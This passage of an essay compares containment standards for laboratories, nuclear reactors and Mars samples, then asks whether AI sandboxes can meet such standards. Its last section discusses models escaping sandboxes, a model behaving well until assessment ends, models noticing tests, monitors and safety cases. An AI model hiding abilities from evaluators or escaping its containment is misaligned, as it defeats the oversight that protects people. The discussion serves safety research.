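The filters that clean the air in safety cabinets do have a numerical standard. These high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters by definition stop at least 99.97 per cent of particles 0.3 micrometres across, so up to 300 in a million get through. A level 4 laboratory passes its exhaust air through two of them in a row, and if the second works as well as the first, the expected number falls to at most 0.09. Multiplying the failure rates is safer here than it was for layers of software, because 0.3 micrometres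 is about the hardest size to catch. The filters catch both larger and smaller particles more easily, so the particles that get through the first filter aren't especially hard for the second to stop. Both filters can still fail for the same reason, such as a technician fitting them badly.

### Asilomar and the weakened bacterium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend the riskiest experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

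The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had almost no evidence about the danger of recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the strength of the containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to use biological barriers as well as physical ones. A biological barrier is a host bacterium that can't live outside the laboratory, so any that a technician carries out on a sleeve should die.

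In 1976, NIH began requiring researchers doing certain experiments to use a weakened host and show that no more than about one in 100 million host cells would preserve the inserted DNA under specified conditions resembling those outside the laboratory. The first bacterium to qualify was the *E. coli* strain χ1776. Its designers had removed its ability to make a substance that it needs for its cell wall and would rarely find outside the laboratory. They had also made it sensitive to bile, so it would be unlikely to survive in the human gut.

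A limit of one in 10⁸ is unusual because researchers can measure it directly. A millilitre of healthy bacterial culture contains about a billion cells, so a tester can expose that many to the hostile conditions in an afternoon and count the colonies that grow afterwards. At the permitted rate, about ten colonies would grow.

The limit applies to each cell, not to each accident. A litre of that culture contains about 10¹² cells, so if somebody poured it down the sink, the rule would allow 10,000 survivors. Whether that is too many depends on what the inserted DNA does, which the limit does not reflect. NIH therefore required good laboratories as well. From 1978 it relaxed many of the rules, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared.

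### What has got out of laboratories

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review of how laboratories certify their safety, cites a worldwide count of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021. These incidents involved 51 kinds of microbe, and eight of the incidents were fatal. Procedural mistakes by laboratory staff accounted for 69.3 per cent of the incidents, and better filters and thicker walls would have done little to prevent most of those.

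The true number is certainly higher. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* points out that no list is complete, partly because laboratories report their own accidents. Investigators also often fail to learn how a worker became infected.

The best evidence comes from places where the law requires reports. American laboratories sent CDC 639 reports of possible releases of the most strictly regulated microbes and toxins between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven reports described an infected worker, none of whom died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had permission to work with these materials in 2010, so if the number was similar throughout, there was roughly one infection for every 6,800 person-years of work. This is a good record for workers, but eleven infections are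 too few to show how often an infection would start an outbreak. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) described nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were well educated and had years of experience.

Laboratory infections sometimes spread beyond the laboratory. After the SARS epidemic of 2003 ended, the virus escaped from laboratories six times: once in Singapore, once in Taiwan and four times from the same level 3 laboratory in China. One of the researchers infected in China passed the virus to their mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected others. The escape in Taiwan happened even though the laboratory had the highest containment rating, level 4.

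### The drains at Pirbright

In August 2007, cattle near Pirbright, in the south of England, fell ill with foot-and-mouth disease. The disease rarely affects people, but it spreads so fast among farm animals that British authorities slaughtered more than six million of them to end an epidemic in 2001. The 2007 strain came from an outbreak forty years earlier and no longer circulated among animals, but it was present at Pirbright, where a government-funded research institute and a vaccine company shared a site licensed for the most dangerous animal viruses.

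Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, investigated and thought that waste water containing live virus had most likely leaked from the site's old drains on its way to the final chemical treatment. The pipes were cracked and some manholes were not properly sealed. Although nobody could prove every step, heavy rain had probably brought the virus to the surface, where building contractors were working, and their vehicles could have carried contaminated mud past the first farm.

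The laboratories had filtered air and controlled doors, but containment also depended on an underground drainpipe. Those responsible had known for some time that the drains needed work but had not agreed on who should pay. The outbreak infected animals on eight farms.

The escape at Pirbright was a failure of maintenance more than of the standard, since the site had always needed watertight drains. But it shows a weakness of standards that consist of required practices. A site can satisfy most of a long list while one neglected item lets the virus out, and it has no overall measurement that would reveal the problem, as nuclear engineers do.

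### From a dose to a leak rate

A nuclear reactor's containment building is a thick shell of steel or concrete around the reactor. It is the last physical barrier in the reactor's defence in depth, and its main purpose is to hold radioactive gas and steam if the fuel melts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires it to be "essentially leak-tight". The word "essentially" allows for some leakage, since hundreds of pipes and cables pass through the shell and their seals all leak a little.

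NRC gets from a dose of radiation to a permitted leak in five steps:

1. Assume a severe accident that releases a large part of the fuel's radioactive gases and iodine into the building.
2. Choose a leak rate for the building at the highest pressure the accident would cause.
3. Assume unfavourable weather, so that the wind carries the leak towards people with little dilution.
4. Calculate the dose to somebody at the edge of the site during the worst two hours, and to somebody further away for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass, usually calculated over 30 days.
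5. Compare both doses with a reference value of 25 rem, or 250 millisieverts.

If a dose is too high, the designers can tighten the building, move the fence or add equipment that washes iodine out of the air. For a given design and site, they can calculate the highest leak rate that keeps the dose within the limit. Suppose a leak of 1 per cent a day would give a person at the fence 150 rem in the worst two hours. The dose is proportional to the leak, so it falls to 25 rem at one-sixth of that rate, or about 0.17 per cent a day. An owner might then propose a limit of 0.1 per cent a day to leave some margin.

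The 25 rem figure is 250 times the usual annual limit for a member of the public. The NRC uses it to compare designs against an accident that should almost never happen, and does not treat it as an acceptable dose for the public in an emergency.

At a leak rate of 0.1 per cent a day, about 3 per cent of the original air escapes in 30 days (1 − 0.999^30). That is an upper estimate, because the rate applies at peak pressure, and the pressure falls as the building cools. Radioactive decay also reduces the release. Iodine-131, one of the most harmful substances in such an accident, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so even if the leak stayed at its maximum for the whole month, only about 1 per cent of the iodine-131 present at the start would escape.

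### Testing the building under pressure

The rules for leak-testing reactor containment buildings are in Appendix J to Part 50 of the US federal regulations on nuclear energy. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, the rules were still in force on 26 August 2026. Appendix J requires each plant to show that its containment building leaks no more than its own licence conditions allow, and does not set a single leak rate for all plants.

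To test the whole building, operators pump in air to the pressure expected in an accident, close everything and measure how much air escapes. They can't weigh the air, so they calculate its mass from its pressure and temperature. The instruments must be very precise, because at room temperature an error of 0.3 °C in the average temperature changes the result as much as losing 0.1 per cent of the air, which is the leak permitted in a whole day. Between these tests, operators test seals, airlocks and valves one at a time.

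Under one plant's older criteria, published by the NRC, the building could lose no more than 0.1 per cent of its air by weight per day at 47 pounds per square inch above the outside pressure. Testers measured the leak before making repairs, to find out how the building would have performed in an accident just before the test. After repairs, the plant could restart only if the leak was no more than three-quarters of the limit, which left room for the seals to wear.

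Until 1995, US nuclear plant operators had to test the whole containment building for leaks three times in ten years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then added a voluntary alternative that lets buildings with a good record go longer between tests. One plant tested its building in April 1992, and its next full test wasn't due until April 2007.

The schedule was relaxed because NRC had found that the permitted leak could be 10 to 100 times larger without much effect on the estimated risk to the population from severe accidents. Most of that risk comes from accidents in which the building breaks open or the gas bypasses it through a pipe, and very little comes from slow leaks through sound walls. Making the building ten times tighter would therefore protect hardly anybody. Even so, according to the study, a looser limit would save only about 10 per cent of the remaining cost of the leak tests.

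### How safe is safe enough?

The leak rate limits the harm from one assumed accident, but it doesn't determine how often accidents may happen. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, NRC spent several years on that question, and in 1986 it published two numerical goals:

- For an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of being killed by all other accidents.
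- For people living within about ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the first goal is a risk of 5 in 10 million a year. The second is about 2 in a million. NRC chose 0.1 per cent so that a nuclear plant would add very little to the risks its neighbours already faced. The percentage is a judgement, but anyone can understand and dispute it. The goals guide NRC when it writes rules, but individual plants do not have to prove that they meet them.

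Engineers can't observe risks this small, so they calculate them. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply by the chance that each safety system fails. The International Atomic Energy Agency has adopted targets for the results, which the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) summarises as possible precedents for handling samples from Mars. An existing reactor should suffer serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material no more than once in 100,000. Both targets are ten times stricter for future reactors.

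### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. Its emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, whose owners had prepared for one of about 6 metres. The water disabled nearly all the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down.

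The disaster contradicted several assumptions behind the calculations. The owners had badly underestimated how often a large tsunami would happen. Risk studies had generally examined each reactor separately, assuming that an accident would affect only one at a time, but a single wave disabled equipment at several reactors and the staff had to deal with all of them at once. Many studies had also assumed that power would return within hours.

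By the time of the Fukushima accident, the world's power reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years. If every reactor had met the target of one damaged core in 10,000 years, the expected total would have been one or two. Fukushima alone added three in a few days. This is strong evidence against trusting a small calculated risk that leaves out shared causes. It doesn't prove that the calculations for other plants were wrong, since three meltdowns with one cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

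The containment buildings also leaked far more than any test had allowed. The pressure in at least one rose well above the level its designers had planned for, and a leak test at the expected peak pressure does not measure leakage at higher pressures. Hydrogen escaped into the surrounding buildings and exploded there.

The American goals count only deaths from radiation, so they miss most of the harm caused by the Fukushima accident. Radiation killed nobody promptly, and a United Nations scientific committee has found no harm to local residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. Japan might therefore have met both of the NRC's goals. Yet around 160,000 people left their homes, more than 2,000 people in the prefecture died from the effects of evacuation and other hardships, and some land is still closed. Anyone who sets a limit for containment first has to choose which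 harms to count, and the limit's usefulness depends on that choice.

### One in a million for Mars

Nobody knows whether anything lives on Mars. If something does, a spacecraft that brings rocks home might bring it too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, and an international scientific body, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), maintains guidelines for doing so. Unless engineers sterilise the samples, they must seal them for the trip home and open them only in a containment facility. They must also enclose any returning hardware that has touched Mars.

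In 1999 John Rummel, NASA's planetary protection officer, wrote a letter classifying a planned mission to bring back samples from Mars. It required the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle of 0.2 micrometres, about the smallest size scientists then thought a living cell could be, to be less than one in a million. The European Science Foundation gives two reasons for his choice of one in a million. The public and governments already accepted that figure in other fields, and it was strict enough that engineers would have to find out early what containment would cost.

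In 2011 the European Space Agency (ESA) asked the European Science Foundation to review the one-in-a-million limit. The Foundation's study group traced the figure to an American food-safety notice of 1973, which treated a risk that small as essentially zero. The US Food and Drug Administration applied it to cancer from residues in meat, apparently without much consultation, and regulators elsewhere copied it. The group said it was almost impossible to find a justification for the figure. Regulators also differed on whether it applied to a lifetime or a year, and to catching a disease or dying. CDC called the same limit for the sterility of surgical instruments "strictly arbitrary".

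The standard for aircraft systems has a firmer basis. Regulators began with the historical record of about one serious accident per million flying hours and attributed a tenth of those to system failures. That gave a target of one accident per ten million hours from all system failures together. They then arbitrarily assumed about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally, which allows each failure once per billion hours. The assumed number of failures is the only guess, and experience can correct it, but there is no such record for samples from Mars.

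The study group nevertheless kept the one-in-a-million limit on the chance of a release, and tightened the particle size to 0.01 micrometres. Scientists had found smaller microbes since 1999, and the group also wanted to cover anything like a virus. If engineers could not reach 0.01 micrometres at reasonable cost, reviewers might accept the release of a particle of up to 0.05 micrometres, but never a larger one. The requirement ESA adopted limits the probability of a release but doesn't forbid one absolutely. The chance must be no more than one in a million over the first 100 years after the samples leave Mars (Stoll, 2026, *2025 ESF MSR study*).

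### A limit on release, not on harm

The study group stressed that the limit applies to a release, which is only the first step towards harm:

chance of harm = P(release) × P(the particle carries life, given a release) × P(that life does damage, given that it is there)

Engineers can estimate the first factor from the design of the spacecraft. The other two are unknown, but neither can be greater than 1, so the chance of harm from such a release can't exceed one in a million, and most scientists think it is far smaller. This method sets a standard for an unknown danger without requiring anyone to guess about Martian biology.

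The group also explained why it didn't require more. It considered four versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before the science is certain. The strictest version bans an activity unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. Nobody can show that for rocks from Mars, so applying this version would mean cancelling the mission. The group chose a version that requires the best technology available, and added the one-in-a-million limit so that mediocre technology couldn't pass as the best.

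### Objections to the figure

Critics have attacked the criterion from both sides. The most serious complaint is that it takes a limit for one person's risk of cancer and applies it to the whole planet. If each of 8 billion people ran a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 would die. A one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies has the same expected toll, but its worst outcome is incomparably worse. Defenders reply that a release is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe like that. This is probably true, but it relies on the judgement about Martian life that the criterion was meant to avoid.

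Others think the rule is too strict, because meteorites have been bringing Martian rock to Earth for billions of years with no known ill effect. This is more reassuring about hardy organisms that could survive the trip than about fragile ones, because a spacecraft brings its samples home in months and protects them from heat and radiation, while most meteorites spend far longer in space.

Engineers also can't run millions of trials to prove that a mission meets this standard, because it flies only once. The European Science Foundation noted that sensors are often too unreliable to confirm that the outside of a spacecraft is clean enough. Engineers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how the container seals and how hot its surface gets on the way down, and add up the calculated risks of each stage. The total is only as reliable as their list of what could go wrong, as was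 also true at Fukushima.

The receiving laboratory matters because the criterion covers 100 years. Even if the flight used up none of the allowance, a laboratory that stored the samples for a century could have no more than about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a release each year. There were 38 level 4 laboratories in the world around 2010. If there had been that many since 2000, they would have operated for some 800 laboratory-years by 2021, with at least one known escape. The comparison is crude, because a sick worker carried the SARS virus out of the laboratory in Taiwan and Martian samples might never infect anybody, but it suggests that a level 4 rating alone would be very unlikely to satisfy the criterion. *So many serious mistakes in NASA's environmental impact statement*, a post on the blog Science 2.0, makes a related complaint, that NASA relied on such a laboratory without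 considering the smaller particle sizes of 2012. HEPA filters catch very small particles well, so this is weaker evidence against the filters than it sounds. A stronger objection is that the biosafety manual was never meant to guarantee any particular probability.

A new European review, which Stoll presented in January 2026, kept both the size and the probability. It called one in a million "a practical convention". It recommended research into whether recent pandemics had changed what the public will accept, and an immediate reassessment if anyone confirms signs of life on Mars before the samples come back.

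### Where the missions stand

No one has yet applied the criterion to a real sample. The estimated cost of the joint American and European mission had grown to $11 billion, with the samples due in 2040, and the mission lost its funding in early 2026. In November, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (2026) reported that NASA would start a year-long study of cheaper methods in January 2027. NASA will also consider whether it can drop some of the constraints on the mission. In *Mars sample return campaign* (2026), a team assembled by the two space agencies proposed a three-step test for deciding when returned samples are safe enough to leave high containment.

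China may be the first to bring back samples from Mars. It plans to launch Tianwen-3 around 2028 and return about 500 grams of material around 2031. According to Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026), China will build a special laboratory in Hefei to sterilise, open and test the samples, and will follow COSPAR's policies. That pledge covers sealing and testing, but it doesn't obviously commit China to the one-in-a-million figure, which ESA treats as its own way of carrying out the guidelines.

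### What each field accepts

The three fields have arrived at different kinds of standard.

| | Microbes | Reactors | Samples from Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | CDC and NIH in the United States | NRC in the United States | COSPAR for practices, space agencies for the number |
| What it requires | Practices, equipment and rooms suited to the risk | A maximum leak rate for each building | At most a one-in-a-million chance of a release |
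| Where it comes from | Experience and expert judgement | A reference dose in an assumed accident | Convention |
| How people check it | Inspections and yearly equipment tests | Tests of the real building under pressure | Calculation |
| What the record shows | Hundreds of known infections, mostly from human error | Sound buildings leak little, but some accidents exceed the design | Nothing yet |

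None of these standards requires proof that nothing will get out. The reactor standard is the most convincing because engineers derive it from the harm a leak would cause and can test the actual building. They can do this because they know what is inside, how it travels and what a given dose does to a person. Where less is known about the harm, standards rely more on good practice or a round number.

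The softer standards are still useful, because a rule that laboratories can follow has probably prevented more infections than a probability limit nobody could check would have. But supporters of bounded risk can't claim that every dangerous industry has worked out its acceptable risk scientifically. Defenders of airtight containment would have to explain why they demand more of software than regulators demand of a nuclear plant.

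### When to stop adding protection

A limit sets what an operator must achieve, but not whether the operator should go further when doing so is easy. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 addresses this with a general duty, requiring employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this keeping the risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP.

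The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The court held that an employer must compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to avoid it, in money, time and trouble. The employer may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. If the two are about equal, the employer must take the precaution. Under the 1974 Act, an employer on trial also has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

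Suppose a factory has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people, and a new valve would reduce this to one in 100,000. Over 30 years the valve would save 10 × 0.00009 × 30, or 0.027 lives on average. If the engineers value a life saved at £2 million, close to the figure British officials use, the benefit is £54,000. A £200,000 valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the owner might have to spend up to ten times the benefit, or £540,000, to prevent so serious an accident, and would then have to buy the valve. A cost of £5 million would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the owner would not have to buy it. The law doesn't fix the multiple, so owners and regulators can argue about it.

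HSE combines this test with two fixed limits. For accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 or more people, a total risk above one in 100,000 a year is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Below one in 10 million a year, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and doesn't normally press for further reductions. Between the two limits, the operator has to show that the risk is ALARP.

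The European Commission thought this too lenient and took Britain to the European Court of Justice, arguing that employers should be responsible for every accident except those due to unforeseeable or exceptional events. The court rejected the case in 2007, so Britain could keep a duty that falls short of guaranteeing safety.

American nuclear regulators now make the opposite objection to a similar principle, "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which they have long applied to radiation doses. In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed removing ALARA from the radiation rules and relying on explicit limits, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Officials said that ALARA had led to excessive caution and subjective, open-ended demands at very low doses. The NRC's rules for advanced reactors, approved in March, already omit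 the term, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear*. With a fixed limit, an operator knows clearly when the job is finished. But an operator just under the limit has no duty to fix even a hazard that would cost almost nothing to remove, and this is where ALARP does the most good.

A more basic restriction is that ALARP requires an estimate of the risk. The factory owner could decide about the valve only because the engineers had estimated the chance of an accident and the number of deaths. The European Science Foundation considered the radiation version of ALARP for samples from Mars but decided against it because nobody knows what a Martian organism would do. It preferred to require the best available technique at reasonable cost, and to make the space agencies develop something better if that technique couldn't meet the one-in-a-million limit.

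## Can software containment be held to such standards?

To set a leak limit for sandboxes, as the NRC does for reactor buildings, a regulator would have to know what is inside them, how often the boundary fails and how much harm a failure would do. For a capable AI program, nobody has good figures for any of these.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Germs and gases don't search for weaknesses in their containment. The particle size that is hardest for a laboratory's air filter to stop doesn't change, so a technician can test the filter's worst case by using particles of that size. The worst case for a sandbox is whichever flaw the program inside manages to find, and the sandbox's engineers may not know that the flaw exists.

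Reactor engineers can also test a containment building at accident pressure and thicken its walls to leave a margin. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this approach seldom works for software. A program usually fails because of a particular combination of events that nobody anticipated, not because a load has grown too heavy, so testers have no equivalent of pressure to increase.

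Little is known about how often software boundaries fail, because companies tend to disclose escapes one at a time. Anthropic's count of six bad runs in 141,006 was unusual. OpenAI published its first six reports of misbehaving models in September 2026 and warned that they did not show how often such incidents happen, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

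Each new model also changes the hazard. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all *n* projects so far. Someone who starts with no other knowledge should put the chance that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By the same formula, a company whose last ten sandboxes all held should allow a one-in-twelve chance that the next one will fail. Even that estimate assumes that the next model is much like the others, but developers are trying to make it more capable.

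Software is easier to test than a reactor in one respect, because engineers can copy a containment boundary exactly, attack the copy, discard it and start again thousands of times.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that each attempt to get out has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

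(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The times below assume that each trial takes an hour.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
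| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A large company could therefore test a claim of one in a million, but not one in a billion. If an attempt succeeds and the engineers repair the hole, they have to start counting again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this kind of calculation for aircraft software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because the common bugs appear first and each later one takes longer to find. Using records from six real programs, they estimated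 that the last bug that must be fixed to reach this reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe. Someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To believe that it will probably last a million hours, they would have to have been nearly that confident before the test. The extra confidence has to come from something other than the test, such as a proof.

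In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought that this message still held. Faster computers had made very long tests practical, so other doubts now mattered more, such as whether the test equipment would notice a failure. They also complained that nobody collected figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. A regulator could use such figures to estimate the chance that a proof of containment is wrong.

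The rule of 3/*n* also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the real danger. A million copies of one failed attack count as one trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how many routine tests one better test can replace. Kaur was writing about tests for harmful answers, but the calculation applies to boundaries too. Suppose a team of attackers would get through a weak boundary nine times in ten and a strong one only once in ten. If the team fails, the odds that the boundary is weak fall ninefold (0.1 ÷ 0.9). Matching that evidence would take about 4,400 clean results from routine tests that each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through the weak boundary and a 1-in-2,000 chance of getting through the strong one.

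If a team of attackers would fail against any boundary, weak or strong, its failure is no evidence that a particular boundary is strong, however long it tries. Testers therefore need to measure their attackers' skill, which they can do by planting flaws in some copies of the boundary and counting how many the attackers find.

### A program that waits

More tests don't help against an adversary who behaves well until the tests are over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, imagines one who can tell when a system has passed its assessment. Until then the system behaves exactly like a harmless one, so any assessor who passes harmless systems will pass this one just as often. If the approval is permanent and nobody inspects the system afterwards, the adversary can cause at least this many extra harmful events on average:

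*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − γ)

*H* is the number of runs after approval, *v* is the chance of harm in a run when the adversary is active, *p* is the chance when it isn't, and 1 − γ (gamma) is the minimum chance of passing a harmless system that the assessors will accept. With 10,000 runs, a 2 per cent chance of harm when the adversary is active, no chance of harm when it isn't, and assessors who pass 95 per cent of harmless systems, the result is 190. The formula doesn't include the number of tests before approval.

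Singh's adversary is an outsider who interferes with an AI agent. But the argument depends only on what the assessors can see and what the adversary can do, so it applies equally to a model that hides its abilities. It doesn't show that any model does this. A sound boundary would also defeat such an adversary, because it would make *v* no larger than *p* whatever the program tries.

The other remedy is to keep watching, with the power to withdraw the approval. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor with that power cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, though the agent also completed fewer tasks.

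### Naming the attacker

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with terrorists, whose skill and intentions they can't express as a failure rate. They therefore set a *design basis threat*, which describes the attackers a site must be able to withstand. The NRC's version includes trained attackers who are willing to die and have automatic weapons, a vehicle bomb and possibly help from an employee. The NRC keeps their number secret. Its version also covers attacks on the plant's computers. Inspectors stage mock attacks to test whether the guards can stop them, so the owner doesn't have to prove any probability. The government, not the owner, is responsible for defending the plant against an enemy state.

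Choosing which attacker to defend against is still a matter of judgement, as was choosing the one-in-a-million figure for Mars. But people who disagree with the choice can say what they would add to the attacker's description or leave out, and the site can test its defences against the revised version.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, applies the idea to theft. It defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker a developer should probably be able to stop.

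| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for a few days | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker working for several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group of about ten, or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's spies on an ordinary operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The same spies, when the operation is a top priority | $1 billion |

RAND thought that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from government security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since begun drafting recommendations for level 5.

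These levels need several changes when the adversary is the program itself. Unlike a thief, who has to break in, the program starts inside with whatever access its job requires. The operator supplies its computing power, so its resources can't be measured in people and dollars. A containment standard would instead specify which model the boundary must hold, how many copies may work together, how long they run, which tools they have, how much information they have about the defences and whether they can communicate with people. The standard would also expire when a more capable model arrived.

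The operator has an advantage over the guards at a nuclear site, who can't hire real terrorists for a mock attack. The operator owns its adversary and can have copies of it attack a copy of the boundary. OpenAI already does this with its strongest models. Its September 2026 guidelines recommend using versions of the model saved during the training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But a model might not try its hardest, which is another reason to plant flaws and see whether it reports them.

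### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Each level required stricter precautions than the one below. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no serious danger, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help somebody cause a catastrophe, or that showed early signs of acting on their own. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

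The policy kept the laboratories' principle of matching the precautions to the hazard. But biosafety levels are mainly meant to keep the microbe in, while the ASL-3 protections were mainly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights and stop users from getting help with weapons. A model could meet the ASL-3 standard even if no one had shown how well its sandbox would contain it.

For some more capable models, Anthropic's policy included a promise closer to a containment standard. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes the company's promise of an "affirmative case" that would identify the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

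In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to centre on published safety plans and risk reports. It dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The levels had never bound other companies, and the change weakened Anthropic's own commitment to them. By contrast, a laboratory without a level 4 room isn't allowed to grow Ebola just because a rival has done so.

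### Making the case before the run

A regulator can require the developer to argue, in a safety case, that its own precautions are good enough, instead of prescribing them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which failures kill people have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for the most advanced AI models. The 2024 paper treats "safe enough" as meaning that the risk isn't unacceptable, so somebody still has to decide what is acceptable.

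A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can send nothing out of the data centre except through two named connections. The argument would explain how the sandbox, the virtual machine and the network boundary block every other route. The evidence might include a proof about the kernel, the results of attacks on a copy of the system and a check of the network settings on the day. A reviewer could challenge any of these separately.

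Singh and colleagues propose weighing such evidence by the rule that a claim can be no stronger than its weakest necessary support. If the proof is excellent but nobody has checked the settings, the reviewer should treat the claim as unsupported, because averaging the two would hide the missing check.

On 28 September 2026, eight days after a model found a way onto the internet, OpenAI called for developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally be full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases for AI training can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings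 complications that nobody could study beforehand.

OpenAI had already done something similar in August. Help Net Security reported that the company held back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather more evidence about how its models behave.

Like the biosafety manual, the guidelines consist mainly of practices, as The Indian Express describes them. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and every service the model can access, keep records that nobody can alter, and install monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, which is relevant to Singh's problem. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out the later stage when employees use a model with access to the company's own systems.

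By 18 November OpenAI had introduced its own safety cases. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions about a model, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The company therefore both writes and judges the case, whereas the owner of a reactor has to convince the NRC. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

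### Should there be a number?

A safety case can argue for a numerical limit or for a looser standard such as "acceptably safe". The argument for a numerical limit is that it gives engineers a point at which they can stop. In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, Ladkin (2011) writes that engineers used to look for everything that could go dangerously wrong and fix it. The drafters of IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial control systems, thought this was hopeless and instead had engineers measure the risk and reduce it until it was acceptable.

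Opponents reply that nobody can demonstrate the failure rates that matter most. Ladkin (2005) himself advised engineers to give up claims of extremely low failure rates that they couldn't demonstrate. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to show this way. Regulators have sometimes had to approve systems anyway. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 although one of its senior officials admitted that the authority couldn't fully verify the software.

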